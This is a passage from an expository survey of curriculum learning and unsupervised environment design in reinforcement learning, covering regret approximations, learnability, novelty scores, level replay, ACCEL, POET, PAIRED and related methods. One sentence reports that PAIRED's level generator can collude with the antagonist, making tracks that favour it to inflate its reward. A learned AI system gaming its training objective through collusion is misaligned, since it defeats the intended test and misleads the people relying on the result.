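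Improvement on a task is hard to measure because estimates of the success rate are noisy. If a teacher estimates a success rate near 0.5 from 20 attempts, and again later from another 20, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.16, too large to reveal a real improvement of 0.05. Reducing the error to 0.025 would take 800 attempts per estimate for every task under consideration.

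Chaudhary and Behera (2026), in *TEACH*, avoid the extra attempts by using the student's own value estimates. They average the estimated return for a goal over states from stored experience, which gives a confidence score C. The learning progress for goal g is the variance of C over the last n time steps:

δ(g, t) = (1/n) Σₖ (Cₖ(g) − C̄(g))²

C̄ is the mean over the same window, and the teacher favours goals with high variance. Chaudhary and Behera argue that the difference between two value estimates is too noisy and that a longer window filters out fluctuations.

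The window may help, but variance can't distinguish a trend from jitter. The estimates 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.05, whether they occur in that order or as 0.6, 0.2, 0.8, 0.4. The paper's theoretical argument doesn't resolve this, because it links the size of a policy update to how unevenly the value estimates of different actions change, not to their variance over time. The better evidence for the score is that it improved on earlier methods across a set of 11 robot and maze tasks.

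### Two approximations of regret

Many UED methods estimate regret from the student's value estimate, V. The two most common scores are positive value loss and maximum Monte Carlo.

Positive value loss (PVL) starts from the temporal-difference error, δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ), where oₜ is the observation at step t. The error is positive when a step turns out better than the value estimate predicted. The score adds up the errors from each step to the end of the attempt, replaces negative sums with zero, and averages over all T steps:

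PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ, 0)

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much later errors count. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) instead uses the best return the student has ever had on the level, R_max, in place of the unknown best possible return:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ))

An example with four levels shows how both scores can fail. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, with no discounting. For simplicity, V is constant during an attempt and λ is 1. The errors in PVL then add up to the return minus V, and PVL counts a negative total as 0, so the expected score is p(1 − V), where p is the success rate. MaxMC is 1 − V if the student has ever solved the level and −V if it hasn't.

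With a perfect value estimate (V = p), both scores work fairly well. MaxMC equals the true regret on the two levels the student has solved, and PVL equals p(1 − p), which is called learnability. But suppose the nearly mastered level looks cluttered from the start, so V is only 0.4, while the half-solved level looks open, so V is 0.7.

| Level | Success rate p | True regret | Learnability p(1 − p) | Wrong V | MaxMC | PVL |
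|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Solvable, never solved | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Solved half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Nearly mastered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

Both approximations now rank the nearly mastered level first, although it has the lowest regret of the three solvable levels. The scores can mislead even when the value estimate V doesn't put the levels in the wrong order. If V is the same on every level, PVL is proportional to the success rate, and MaxMC gives the half-solved and nearly mastered levels the same score.

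Discounting can add another error to MaxMC by making the score depend partly on the length of the route. According to *TRACED* (2025), which proposes a regret approximation that accounts for the environment's transitions, R_max is the highest undiscounted return, whereas V normally predicts a discounted one. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, a level that the student always solves in 100 steps scores about 0.37 even if V is exactly right, while one that it always solves in 10 steps scores about 0.04.

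The Adaptive Agents Team used a simpler score in its experiments with level replay, a method that stores high-scoring tasks for further training. The score is the average size of the one-step error, |δₜ|, in the last trial of an episode. Large errors at that point suggest that the agent still plays badly after having had time to adapt, while earlier ones may only mean that it is exploring. The team noted that these errors tend to grow as the agent earns more reward. It tried two alternatives based on the agent's internal model of the environment, but one performed worse and the other matched the original score only when the agent had several trials.

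### What the approximations select in practice

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked whether these scores identify useful levels. They used JaxNav, a simulator in which a robot has to cross an 11 by 11 metre map using only laser distance readings, its own velocity and the direction of the goal. They ran the best agent trained by level replay with MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins by success rate. They then ran the agent on those levels again and compared the scores.

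MaxMC did not correlate with learnability and correlated slightly with success rate. PVL correlated weakly with learnability, but it varied so much that it prioritized already solved levels along with useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the cause is poor value estimates, since the robot sees so little of the map.

The correlations come from a single agent, so the levels each method stored throughout training are stronger evidence. The figures below are averages over training and three runs.

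| How the method chose levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level replay with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Level replay with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Highest learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

Most of the levels that the two regret approximations selected were ones the student could already solve almost every time.

Another experiment suggests that the problem is the approximations of regret, not regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues scored levels by 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, and drew only from levels they knew to be solvable. This score is close to true regret, and in the single-robot version of JaxNav it did about as well as learnability. It performed poorly when they included unsolvable levels, because an unsolvable level has p = 0 and so gets the highest score. Using this score therefore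 requires knowing which levels are solvable.

### Sampling for Learnability

Learnability, p(1 − p), can be calculated without a value estimate or a check that the level is solvable. Rutherford and colleagues justify it as the chance that an attempt succeeds, p, times the room for improvement, 1 − p. They also cite an earlier derivation by Tzannetos and colleagues, which shows that in two simple learning settings, choosing the level with the highest learnability gives the largest expected improvement at each training step.

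A formula such as p(1 − p) can come from a model of a student with one parameter, x, which training adjusts. If the student's success rate is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the slope of p with respect to x is exactly p(1 − p). A small change in x therefore changes p most when p is 0.5 and very little when p is close to 0 or 1.

Their algorithm, Sampling for Learnability, has five steps, given here with its default settings:

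1. Generate 5,000 random levels.
2. Run the current policy for 2,000 steps on each level, without training on the results, and record the success rate.
3. Compute p(1 − p) for each level and keep the 1,000 with the highest scores.
4. Perform 50 training updates. For each one, draw half of a batch of 256 levels from the stored set and generate the other half at random.
5. Discard the stored set and start again with the current policy.

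The best settings depended on the environment. In JaxNav, the researchers stored only 100 levels and added no random ones.

Scoring can take more simulation steps than training. In JaxNav, each refresh uses 5,000 × 2,000 = 10 million steps, while the 50 updates that follow use 50 × 256 × 512, or about 6.6 million. Yet a full run took about 46 minutes, compared with 42 for ordinary level replay, because the scoring steps run in parallel and need no gradient calculations. On a slow simulator or a real robot, the extra steps would be much harder to justify.

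Rutherford and colleagues also tested whether the exact formula, p(1 − p), matters or whether excluding levels with success rates of 0 and 1 is enough. Giving all intermediate levels the same score worked worse than p(1 − p), but still better than the older methods. Moving the peak score from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 worked slightly better in JaxNav, while a peak at 0.99 did badly. A score that favoured rarely solved levels matched p(1 − p) in JaxNav but performed poorly in XLand-MiniGrid. The formula seems to be a reasonable compromise between environments, though not the best choice in each.

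Recent work uses both learnability and the older scores. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability to select generated levels, citing the 2024 findings. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, use PVL to decide which levels to train on further.

### Unsolved levels and graded rewards

The main objection to learnability is that it gives a solvable level the student has never solved a score of 0, the same as an unsolvable level. In the table of four levels, that solvable level has the highest regret, 1. Learnability also gives a level with a 2 percent success rate the same score as one with a 98 percent success rate, though the student has far more to gain on the first.

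One reply is that a student can't learn much from a level until it succeeds there at least occasionally. Practice on half-solved levels may help it start solving harder ones, which the next refresh will then select. The experiment with near-true regret gives this some support, because that score prioritized solvable levels the student had never solved and did no better than learnability in JaxNav. The reply is weaker where the reward is more informative. JaxNav itself gives small rewards for moving closer to the goal, so a robot can learn something from a level it has never finished, but the success rate does not reflect this.

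*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* uses a different score, Maximised Negative Advantage, to try to find hard levels. It criticises PVL for rewarding levels where the agent does better than expected, since the agent usually does worse than expected on hard levels. It also criticises MaxMC for needing at least one good attempt.

The new score detects opportunities that the student reached but failed to use. Suppose the value estimate is 0.3 at the start and 0.9 at a later point, with no reward in between and no discounting. In a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same results, a player could return to that later point and expect 0.9. If both estimates are right, the student's regret is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The working version averages similar differences over the whole attempt.

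The method works only if V is not too high. V may rise as the student approaches a goal it can see behind a wall with no opening, which would give an unsolvable level a high score. The paper's remedy is to set the score to zero for every level the student has never solved, but this again excludes solvable levels it has not yet solved. The score still has an advantage on rarely solved levels, because it can identify them with far fewer attempts than it takes to measure a low success rate.

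A second objection is that learnability requires every attempt to end in success or failure. Many tasks have graded rewards, including those in XLand 2.0, where the agent earns more the longer it keeps the goal satisfied. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledged this limit and suggested using the variance of rewards over repeated attempts. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) developed the idea. When returns are either 0 or 1, their variance is exactly p(1 − p), the learnability score, so variance naturally extends the score to other deterministic environments. If the environment is deterministic and starts each attempt in the same way, any variation must come from the student's own choices, and the student can improve by repeating the better ones.

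Variance depends on the scale of the rewards, so variance scores are hard to compare between levels unless rewards are on a common scale. For example, a level on which the student gets 10 half the time and 12 the other half has a variance of 1. This is four times the maximum for a level where the reward is 0 or 1, even though the student may already be close to the best possible return.

### Novelty

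Some teachers also favour levels that give the student new kinds of experience. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) reviews early methods of measuring this novelty and their practical drawbacks. The Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET) compared the parameters of levels, but this requires a hand-designed description of each level, and the same parameters can produce different levels that lead to different behaviour. Its successor compared how a population of agents ranked on each level, which required evaluating many agents. A third method compared the student's trajectories on pairs of levels, which took a lot of computation.

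Teoh and colleagues propose a framework called CENIE, which compares a level with the student's recent experience as a whole. Their implementation has four steps:

1. Store the student's recent state-action pairs, meaning the situations it was in and what it did there.
2. Fit a Gaussian mixture, a probability distribution made of several bell-shaped clusters, to the stored pairs.
3. Run the student on a candidate level and calculate how probable each new pair is under that distribution.
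4. Average the negative logarithms of those probabilities.

For a set X of new pairs and a fitted mixture Γ, the score is

Novelty = −(1/|X|) Σₓ log p(x | Γ)

Strictly, p is a probability density. A familiar pair with p = 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the sum, while an unfamiliar one with p = 0.001 contributes 6.9. If 10 percent of a level's pairs are unfamiliar, its score is about 1.3, nearly twice that of an entirely familiar level. The store holds only a fixed number of recent pairs, so situations the student hasn't met for a long time can count as new again, which helps reduce forgetting.

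A level's novelty score depends on where the student goes in it. If the student gets stuck in a familiar corridor at the start, the level scores low no matter what lies beyond. High novelty also doesn't mean the student can learn to solve the level. Teoh and colleagues therefore combine novelty with a regret approximation, and report that this improved generalisation over regret alone.

### Impossible goals and goals decided by chance

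Impossible goals are a problem for novelty scores, because an unsolvable level may well lead the student into unfamiliar situations. Most of the other scores give such goals a value of zero. Goals that depend on luck are a bigger problem. If a goal comes true in half of all attempts whatever the student does, there is nothing to learn, so the true regret is zero. The table assumes accurate value estimates and the same simplifications as before.

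| Score | Impossible goal | Goal decided by a coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| True regret | 0 | 0 |
| No-op filter | Rejects it | Almost always rejects it |
| Learning progress | 0 | 0 on average, but noisy |
| PVL | 0 | 0.25 |
| MaxMC | 0 | 0.5 |
| Learnability | 0 | 0.25, the maximum |
| Novelty | High if the states are unfamiliar | High if the states are unfamiliar |

Learnability can give its highest score to a goal whose outcome is random, even though the student can learn nothing from it. Rutherford and colleagues therefore restrict the measure to deterministic environments. The no-op filter handles such goals better because a policy that does nothing succeeds by chance as often as the agent does. But if the agent must first pull a lever that gives a reward at random, doing nothing never succeeds, and the task can pass the filter.

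Learning progress has the clearest theoretical advantage here, because results that depend on luck don't improve with practice. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, tested learning progress on a real robot arm. The arm could reach two joysticks, one of which moved a second robot. That robot could push a ball, which controlled a light and a sound. The learner set itself goals of the form "make this object follow this path" for 15 objects, including its own hand, the light and the sound. It could not control eight of them, two of which moved at random and six of which never moved.

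After trying for a goal, the learner compared the result with its result for the most similar earlier goal. Its learning progress was the difference between the two results' distances from the new goal. In 80 percent of choices, it favoured objects with high average progress and ignored those with none, and in the rest it chose an object at random. Without the random choices, it might never have returned to an object that it could learn to control but had not yet managed to move.

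Estimated progress stayed at zero for each object until the robot found a way to control it. The learner shifted its attention from easier objects to harder ones, as the researchers had hoped. But a version that chose among all 15 objects at random explored about as well, even though more than half of its choices were objects it could not control. One likely reason is that both versions reused what they learned from every attempt. Trying to move the left joystick led to contact with the right one in about 5 percent of attempts, compared with almost none when the robot moved at random. With only three runs per method, the study shows that learning progress can steer a learner away from impossible goals, but not that this makes it learn more.

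*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) rewards agents for learning progress while they explore, and finds this more efficient and more robust to noise than rewarding prediction errors, which stay high wherever outcomes are random. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes estimating progress from changes in the network's parameters instead of its performance. To test whether a score can tell learnable structure from noise, it uses four groups of images whose labels carry 0, 50, 67 and 75 percent irreducible noise.

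A teacher can also limit how long it spends on a level. Liu and Chen arrange levels into paths of increasing difficulty and move on to the next level when the student's average return reaches a set threshold. In the first stage of training, the teacher abandons a path and starts another if the student hasn't reached the threshold after a fixed number of tries. This limits the time lost to levels that are impossible or decided by luck, though the teacher will also give up on some levels the student could have learned with more practice.

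## How new tasks are found: replay, editing and learned generators

A teacher that ranks levels by score also needs a source of levels. The simplest approach is to sample them from the simulator's random generator and store the ones that turn out to be useful. Other methods edit the stored levels or train a neural network to design new ones.

### Prioritised level replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced a teacher that never designs a level. It only needs to be able to return to one, for example by reusing the random seed that produced it. The teacher keeps a buffer of past levels, with a score for each and a record of when the student last played it. It then repeats four steps:

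1. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
2. For a new level, ask the generator. For a replay, draw from the buffer, favouring levels that have high scores or that the student hasn't played for a long time.
3. Let the student play the level, and train on the result.
4. Update the level's score and the time of its last attempt.

The chance of replaying level i is a mixture of two distributions:

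P(i) = (1 − ρ) · (1/rankᵢ)^(1/β) / Σⱼ (1/rankⱼ)^(1/β) + ρ · (c − Cᵢ) / Σⱼ (c − Cⱼ)

The highest-scoring level has rank 1. The student has made c attempts so far and last played level i on attempt Cᵢ, so c − Cᵢ measures staleness. A smaller β concentrates replay on the top ranks, and ρ sets the weight of staleness. Jiang and colleagues include staleness because a score describes the student as it was when it last played the level. They use ranks because drawing levels in proportion to their scores, or always taking the top one, tended to work worse.

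Suppose a buffer holds four mazes after 1,000 attempts, with β = 1 and ρ = 0.1. Each maze's score is its learnability, p(1 − p).

| Maze | Success rate | Score | Attempts since last played | Share from rank | Share from staleness | Chance of replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 10 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.434 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 40 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.224 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.09 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.164 |
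| D | 0.98 | 0.02 | 350 | 0.12 | 0.70 | 0.178 |

Maze A has a wall across the middle with a single gap, and the goal is 10 steps away on the far side. The student finds the gap half the time, so it is most likely to replay this maze. Maze D has the lowest score but is slightly more likely to be replayed than maze C, because its score was last updated 350 attempts ago and the student may have forgotten the route. After more practice, the student solves maze A 95 percent of the time. The maze's score falls to about 0.05, now the third highest, and its chance of replay drops to about 14 percent. This shift happens without anyone deciding that maze A is harder than maze D or when the student should move on from it.

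In the original experiments, replay significantly improved generalisation on 10 of the 16 Procgen games compared with uniform sampling. The method is still a standard component. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses it to choose among levels generated by a learned world model, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses the same replay formula for its buffer.

### Training only on replayed levels

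Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, changed step 3. In their robust variant, the student still plays new levels so that the teacher can score them, but it learns only from levels the teacher has chosen to replay. They also replaced the original score, the average size of the student's value errors, with positive value loss or maximum Monte Carlo.

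The argument for discarding data from random levels is that training on these levels biases the student towards policies that suit unstructured levels, rather than the rare levels where it does badly.

Experiments support the change. In a car-racing simulator, the students trained on random closed tracks and were tested on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, which are too intricate for the training generator to produce. With replay half the time, the robust variant did significantly better than ordinary replay, although it trained on half as much data and made half as many updates. It also did better on held-out mazes, but in that comparison both methods made the same number of training updates, so the robust variant needed more simulation.

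### Editing levels that already work

Replay can only keep what the random generator produces. Mazes with several full walls almost never come up at random, so a replay teacher would probably never find one. If it found a maze with one good wall, it could store the maze but couldn't add a second wall.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, added editing to robust replay. Their method, ACCEL, works as follows:

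1. Put some starting levels in the buffer. In the maze experiments, these are empty rooms.
2. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay a stored one.
3. If the level is new, let the student play it without training, and store it if its score is high enough.
4. If it is a replay, train the student on it, then make a handful of random changes to the level.
5. Let the student play the edited level without training. Score both versions, and keep those that meet the threshold.

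Maze A, which the student now solves 95 percent of the time, could lead to edits like these:

| Edit to maze A | Effect | Success rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a block in a far corner | Route unchanged | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Fill the gap | Goal sealed off | 0 | 0 |
| Fill the gap and open one at the end of the wall | Route grows from 10 to 18 steps | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The third version goes to the top of the buffer. After the student has practised on it, the teacher edits it too, perhaps adding the start of a second wall. Complicated mazes can build up this way from small changes, each useful to the student at the time.

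The method relies on levels a few edits apart having similar regret. This can fail, as in Maze A, where adding one block in the gap reduces the regret to zero. ACCEL can tolerate such failures because it scores each edited level before training on it, but each one still uses up an attempt.

Parker-Holder and colleagues tested the students on mazes designed by people. ACCEL's average success rate over the middle half of the results approached 100 percent, compared with less than 80 percent for robust replay. On random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, far larger than the training mazes, ACCEL's students succeeded 53 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for students trained with robust replay. In a two-legged walking task with eight terrain parameters, ACCEL reached nearly 75 percent of the best possible return, almost three times as much as robust replay.

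Some of that advantage came from starting with simple levels. When the researchers tested the two changes separately, editing helped by itself, but in the walking task the simple start mattered more. They point out that a simple start isn't always available, since in hide-and-seek, for example, a level that is easy for the agents may need a fairly complicated layout.

### POET's paired populations

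Evolving levels was not new in 2022. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, had already evolved obstacle courses for a two-legged walker. POET keeps a population of environments, each paired with its own agent. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes the main loop:

1. At intervals, find the environments whose agents have passed a minimum score, and mutate some of them to make new environments.
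2. Train each agent in its own environment.
3. Transfer agents between environments.

Transfer between courses distinguishes this method from a set of separate training runs. An agent may learn a way of walking on one course that it would never have found on a second, and then use it on the second. Wang and colleagues call such intermediate solutions stepping stones.

POET produces a collection of specialists, whereas ACCEL trains one general agent. POET also needs a range of acceptable difficulty set by hand, which for the walker was a return between 50 and 300 on a new course. Using regret removes the need for such a range, because regret is low on both mastered and impossible levels in any environment.

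ACCEL reached courses of similar difficulty to POET's with less than 0.5 percent of the simulation steps, by the more cautious of Parker-Holder and colleagues' two figures. But its agent succeeded only 12 percent of the time on a held-out set of extremely challenging courses, compared with 1 percent for robust replay. On six courses modelled on ones that POET had solved, nine of ten ACCEL runs solved at least one course at least once in 100 attempts. This comparison puts ACCEL at a disadvantage, because each POET agent practised on one exact terrain, while ACCEL's agent faced a new terrain with the same parameters every time. Still, POET's specialists may well be better on the hardest individual courses.

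### PAIRED's learned generator

Random edits use no knowledge of what makes a level useful. A neural network could in principle learn this and design good levels directly. Dennis and colleagues introduced UED with PAIRED, a method that trains such a generator together with two students. The protagonist is the student the researchers want to train, and the antagonist is used to show what is achievable.

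1. The generator builds a maze one object at a time. It places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks.
2. Both students play the maze several times.
3. The regret estimate is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. Training rewards the generator and the antagonist for a larger gap, and the protagonist for a smaller one. (In a variant, the two students simply learn from the maze's own reward.)

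If the goal is sealed off, both students fail and the generator gets no reward. Under the maze rewards from the first section, a student that never reaches the goal gets −2.00. If only the antagonist succeeds, a maze with a 20-step route gives a gap of 0.20 − (−2.00) = 2.20, while one with a 5-step route gives 0.80 − (−2.00) = 2.80. The generator therefore gets the most reward for the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the generator has to find a harder one.

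In 2020, PAIRED's protagonist solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40 percent of trials and a hand-designed maze in 18 percent. An agent trained by domain randomisation solved neither. PAIRED did much worse with a generator that went through the grid tile by tile and chose what to put on each. The longest routes that students learned to solve averaged about 2 steps instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained generator of this kind makes mostly impossible mazes, so both students fail and the generator gets no signal to learn from.

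Selecting well from randomly generated tasks worked better than training a generator. Jiang and colleagues found that both forms of replay, after well under 250 million training steps, outperformed PAIRED on held-out mazes even when PAIRED had 3 billion. A generator that learns by gradient updates adapts slowly to a changing student, whereas the priorities in a replay buffer can change after one attempt. Adding a replay buffer improved PAIRED, but the combination still did worse than domain randomisation in car racing.

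The gap between the students can also grow because the generator helps the antagonist instead of testing both students fairly. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists PAIRED as a case of collusion because its generator has an incentive to do this. In car racing, the generator often made simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. This is one of several ways learned generators can become unstable.

### The minimax-regret game

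PAIRED's contest has a precise form. The student chooses a policy π and the teacher chooses levels θ. The teacher wants regret to be high and the student wants it to be low, so one side's gain is the other's loss. The student's objective is

minimise over π: max over θ of Regret(π, θ)

A policy that achieves this is a minimax-regret policy. It has the smallest possible worst-case shortfall from what could have been achieved.

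A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the generator and antagonist act as a single player and the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy.

They also show that such a policy succeeds on every solvable level if two conditions hold. First, some policy must be able to succeed on all of these levels. Second, the gap between the lowest return that counts as a success and the highest that counts as a failure must be larger than the difference between any two successful returns or any two failing ones.

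To prove this, suppose a policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Its regret is less than C on every level, because its return and the best return are both successes on a solvable level and both failures on an unsolvable one. Any policy that fails a solvable level has a regret of at least C there, so it can't have the smallest worst-case regret.

A teacher could instead look for the levels where the student's return is lowest, which is called minimax training. The trouble is that unsolvable levels usually give the lowest return of all. An example from Dennis and colleagues is easy to picture as two mazes, one of them with the goal sealed off:

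| Policy | Return in open maze | Return in sealed maze | Lowest return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Search for the goal | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

A student that minimises its largest regret should search, but one that maximises its lowest return should stand still. Dennis and colleagues saw this problem in training when they let an adversary push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Under minimax training, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there once the adversary had its full strength, while PAIRED's adversary kept the task possible.

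Maximising the average return has a different weakness, which is that it can favour a policy that fails completely on some levels. Suppose one policy gets 75 on each of five levels, while five specialists each fail a different level, getting 0 there and 100 on the other four. Each specialist has the higher average, 80, but a regret of 100 on the level it fails. The first policy's regret is never more than 25. This comparison assumes that the student must choose a single policy. If it picked a specialist at random for each attempt, its expected return would be 80 on every level, for a regret of only 20, but it would still fail a fifth of the time. The guarantee of success therefore doesn't necessarily hold for policies that act at random, as most of these students do during training.

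The larger difficulty is that practical methods don't meet the assumptions:

- **Equilibrium.** Nothing guarantees that training reaches one. Jiang and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't include convergence.
- **Best policy.** PAIRED replaces it with an antagonist that is still learning. If the antagonist and generator don't coordinate, the theory guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak.
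- **Accurate scores.** Replay and ACCEL use approximations of regret, which in JaxNav mostly selected levels the student had already mastered.
- **Full search.** The teacher in the theory can choose the worst level in the entire space. A replay teacher can choose only among levels it has found, and it draws from them by rank and staleness instead of always taking the worst.

For ordinary replay, Jiang and colleagues calculate how much training on random levels can worsen the student's worst-case regret. If a fraction p of training uses replayed levels and returns lie between B⁻ and B⁺, the student's worst-case regret at equilibrium is within 2(B⁺ − B⁻)(1 − p) of the best possible. With returns from 0 to 1 and replay half the time, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1 anyway. It falls to 0.2 with 90 percent replay and to 0 with training only on replayed levels.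 This result is the formal argument for the robust variant. In practice, the theory is better evidence for choosing regret as an objective than for expecting any particular trained agent to succeed everywhere.

### A setter with explicit requirements

A generator can also be trained without a contest. A year before PAIRED, Racanière, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network called the setter to propose goals for a student, the solver (*Automated curricula through setter-solver interactions*, 2019). A third network, the judge, predicted whether the solver would succeed. The setter chose goals within an environment but didn't design the environment.

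The setter was trained to propose valid goals, meaning ones that some policy could reach, and to cover the space of goals instead of repeating a few. It was also trained to match a requested feasibility, which is the current solver's chance of reaching the goal.

No one could list the valid goals in advance, so the setter learned from whatever the solver had achieved, even by accident. If the solver was looking for something green and ended up facing something blue, blue became an example of a valid goal. To meet the feasibility requirement, the researchers drew a target success rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and trained the setter to produce a goal that the judge predicted the solver would reach at that rate. The solver therefore practised on goals of varied difficulty, not only those with the highest regret. The coverage requirement rewarded the setter for producing varied goals.

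In a 3D room where the solver had to bring two given colours together in its view, removing any of the three requirements made performance substantially worse. When the goal was a single colour, some combinations of fewer requirements were enough.

The setter performed worse when the possible goals changed from one attempt to the next. In a grid world called alchemy, the solver picks up coloured objects that combine irreversibly, so what it can make depends on which objects are present. A setter that could observe the grid trained the solver almost as well as one that drew from the true set of possible tasks, but with more objects and colours it could not reliably generate feasible goals. Unlike a replay teacher, which can just let the student try a task, the setter had to infer what was possible in each world before it could propose a sensible goal.

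### Choosing instructions and levels together

The same problem of matching goals to worlds arises when a teacher draws both at random. If each step of an instruction has an independent one-in-three chance of finding what it needs in a random level, a level will have everything a five-step instruction needs only once in 243 draws on average. Even that level may be impossible to complete, for example because the key to a door is locked behind it.

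ATLAS, which Furelos-Blanco and colleagues released in 2025 and formally published in 2026, applies robust replay and ACCEL to pairs of an instruction and a level. Each instruction is a small finite-state machine that advances when a given event occurs, such as the agent facing a ball or carrying a red key. There are 889 possible events. In the main experiments, instructions had one to five steps and levels had up to six rooms. When instructions and levels were sampled separately, only 2.7 percent of the pairs were solvable.

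The replay version stores pairs with high estimated regret and trains only on those. The ACCEL version also edits them. It can move the agent, add or remove rooms and objects, change an event, or lengthen or shorten the instruction. If the agent gets partway through an instruction, the teacher can also create a new task that either ends at the point the agent reached or starts from there.

The test set contained 150 hand-designed problems, and the researchers tested the agent from each of five training runs 10 times on each problem. Some problems required planning ahead. In one, the agent had to face a square, but unlocking the door to one of the squares made the task impossible. Others did not mention necessary steps, such as picking up a key. The researchers also measured success on the hardest fraction of a large random sample.

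Replay and ACCEL did far better than domain randomisation and were about equal to each other on average. ACCEL learned faster early on and did better on the hardest problems. It also did well when it started with only one-step instructions in a single room with one object, so that editing produced all further complexity.

In an ablation, the researchers allowed instructions to mention only objects in the sampled level, which raised the share of solvable pairs to 83.4 percent. Domain randomisation then matched the other methods, at about 91.6 percent on the test set, while replay and ACCEL gained only 1 to 3 points. For these tasks, the curriculum helped mainly by filtering out impossible pairs, which a better sampler could do nearly as well. Unlike regret-based selection, though, such a sampler requires someone to know which objects each instruction needs.

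Editing worked best with many changes at a time. Compared with the default of 7 to 10 edits, performance fell by about 40 percent with single edits and about 15 percent with three, but hardly changed with 20. This doesn't fit well with the idea that ACCEL works because neighbouring levels have similar regret. The reason may be that an instruction and a level often have to change together, and a single edit can change only one of them.

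### When the student can play only a few levels

All of these methods assume that the student can try a very large number of levels. Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, study the case where each student gets only 50 training levels. Random search has little chance of finding useful levels in 50 draws, so their method, SHED, trains a teacher on a series of students and then reuses that teacher on new students.

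The teacher needs to know what the current student can do. SHED describes the student's policy by its scores on a fixed set of 10 or 15 evaluation levels. Two students with the same average score can then get different training levels if one is weak on gaps and the other on stairs. The loop is:

1. Start a new student and measure its scores on the evaluation levels.
2. Let the teacher use those scores to choose the parameters of a training level.
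3. Train the student there, then measure its scores again.
4. Reward the teacher for the total improvement, minus a penalty if the improvement is uneven.
5. Repeat until the student has had 50 training levels, then start again with another student.

Each choice by the teacher takes a whole round of student training, so real examples are slow to collect. SHED therefore trains a diffusion model, a type of generative model that turns random noise into realistic data, to predict how a student's scores will change after training on a given level. The teacher learns from these predictions as well as from real examples.

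Li and colleagues compared SHED with domain randomisation, PAIRED and two versions of ACCEL on a lunar lander, the two-legged walker and mazes that a language model generated from the teacher's settings. SHED's students performed best on unseen levels in all three environments, over five runs. Without the synthetic data, SHED only matched the stronger version of ACCEL on the lander and the mazes, so much of its advantage there comes from that data.

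The figure of 50 training levels excludes the teacher's training and the students' tests. Training the teacher took about 2,500 levels, which is worthwhile only if many students will use it. Each student also has to be tested after every training level. With 15 evaluation levels, that means at least 750 test attempts for each walker, which would be a serious burden on a real robot.

The penalty for uneven improvement may also cause trouble, because it divides the spread of the changes by their average and so becomes very large when the average is close to zero. If a student improves by 0.11 on one evaluation level and declines by 0.09 on another, the penalty before weighting is about 14, while the total improvement is only 0.02. SHED did well with the few parameters in these experiments, but Li and colleagues expect it to lose efficiency when the teacher has many parameters to set. Methods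 based on random generation may scale better in that case.

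## Tasks written by language models and curricula for language agents

The teachers described so far adjust settings that a person defined in advance, such as the positions of walls or the width of a gap. A language model can write a whole level as a program, which allows a much wider range of tasks, and it can apply some general knowledge of what makes a sensible exercise. Language models are now also trained as students, on generated tasks that involve tools, databases and customers.

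### From choosing tasks to writing them

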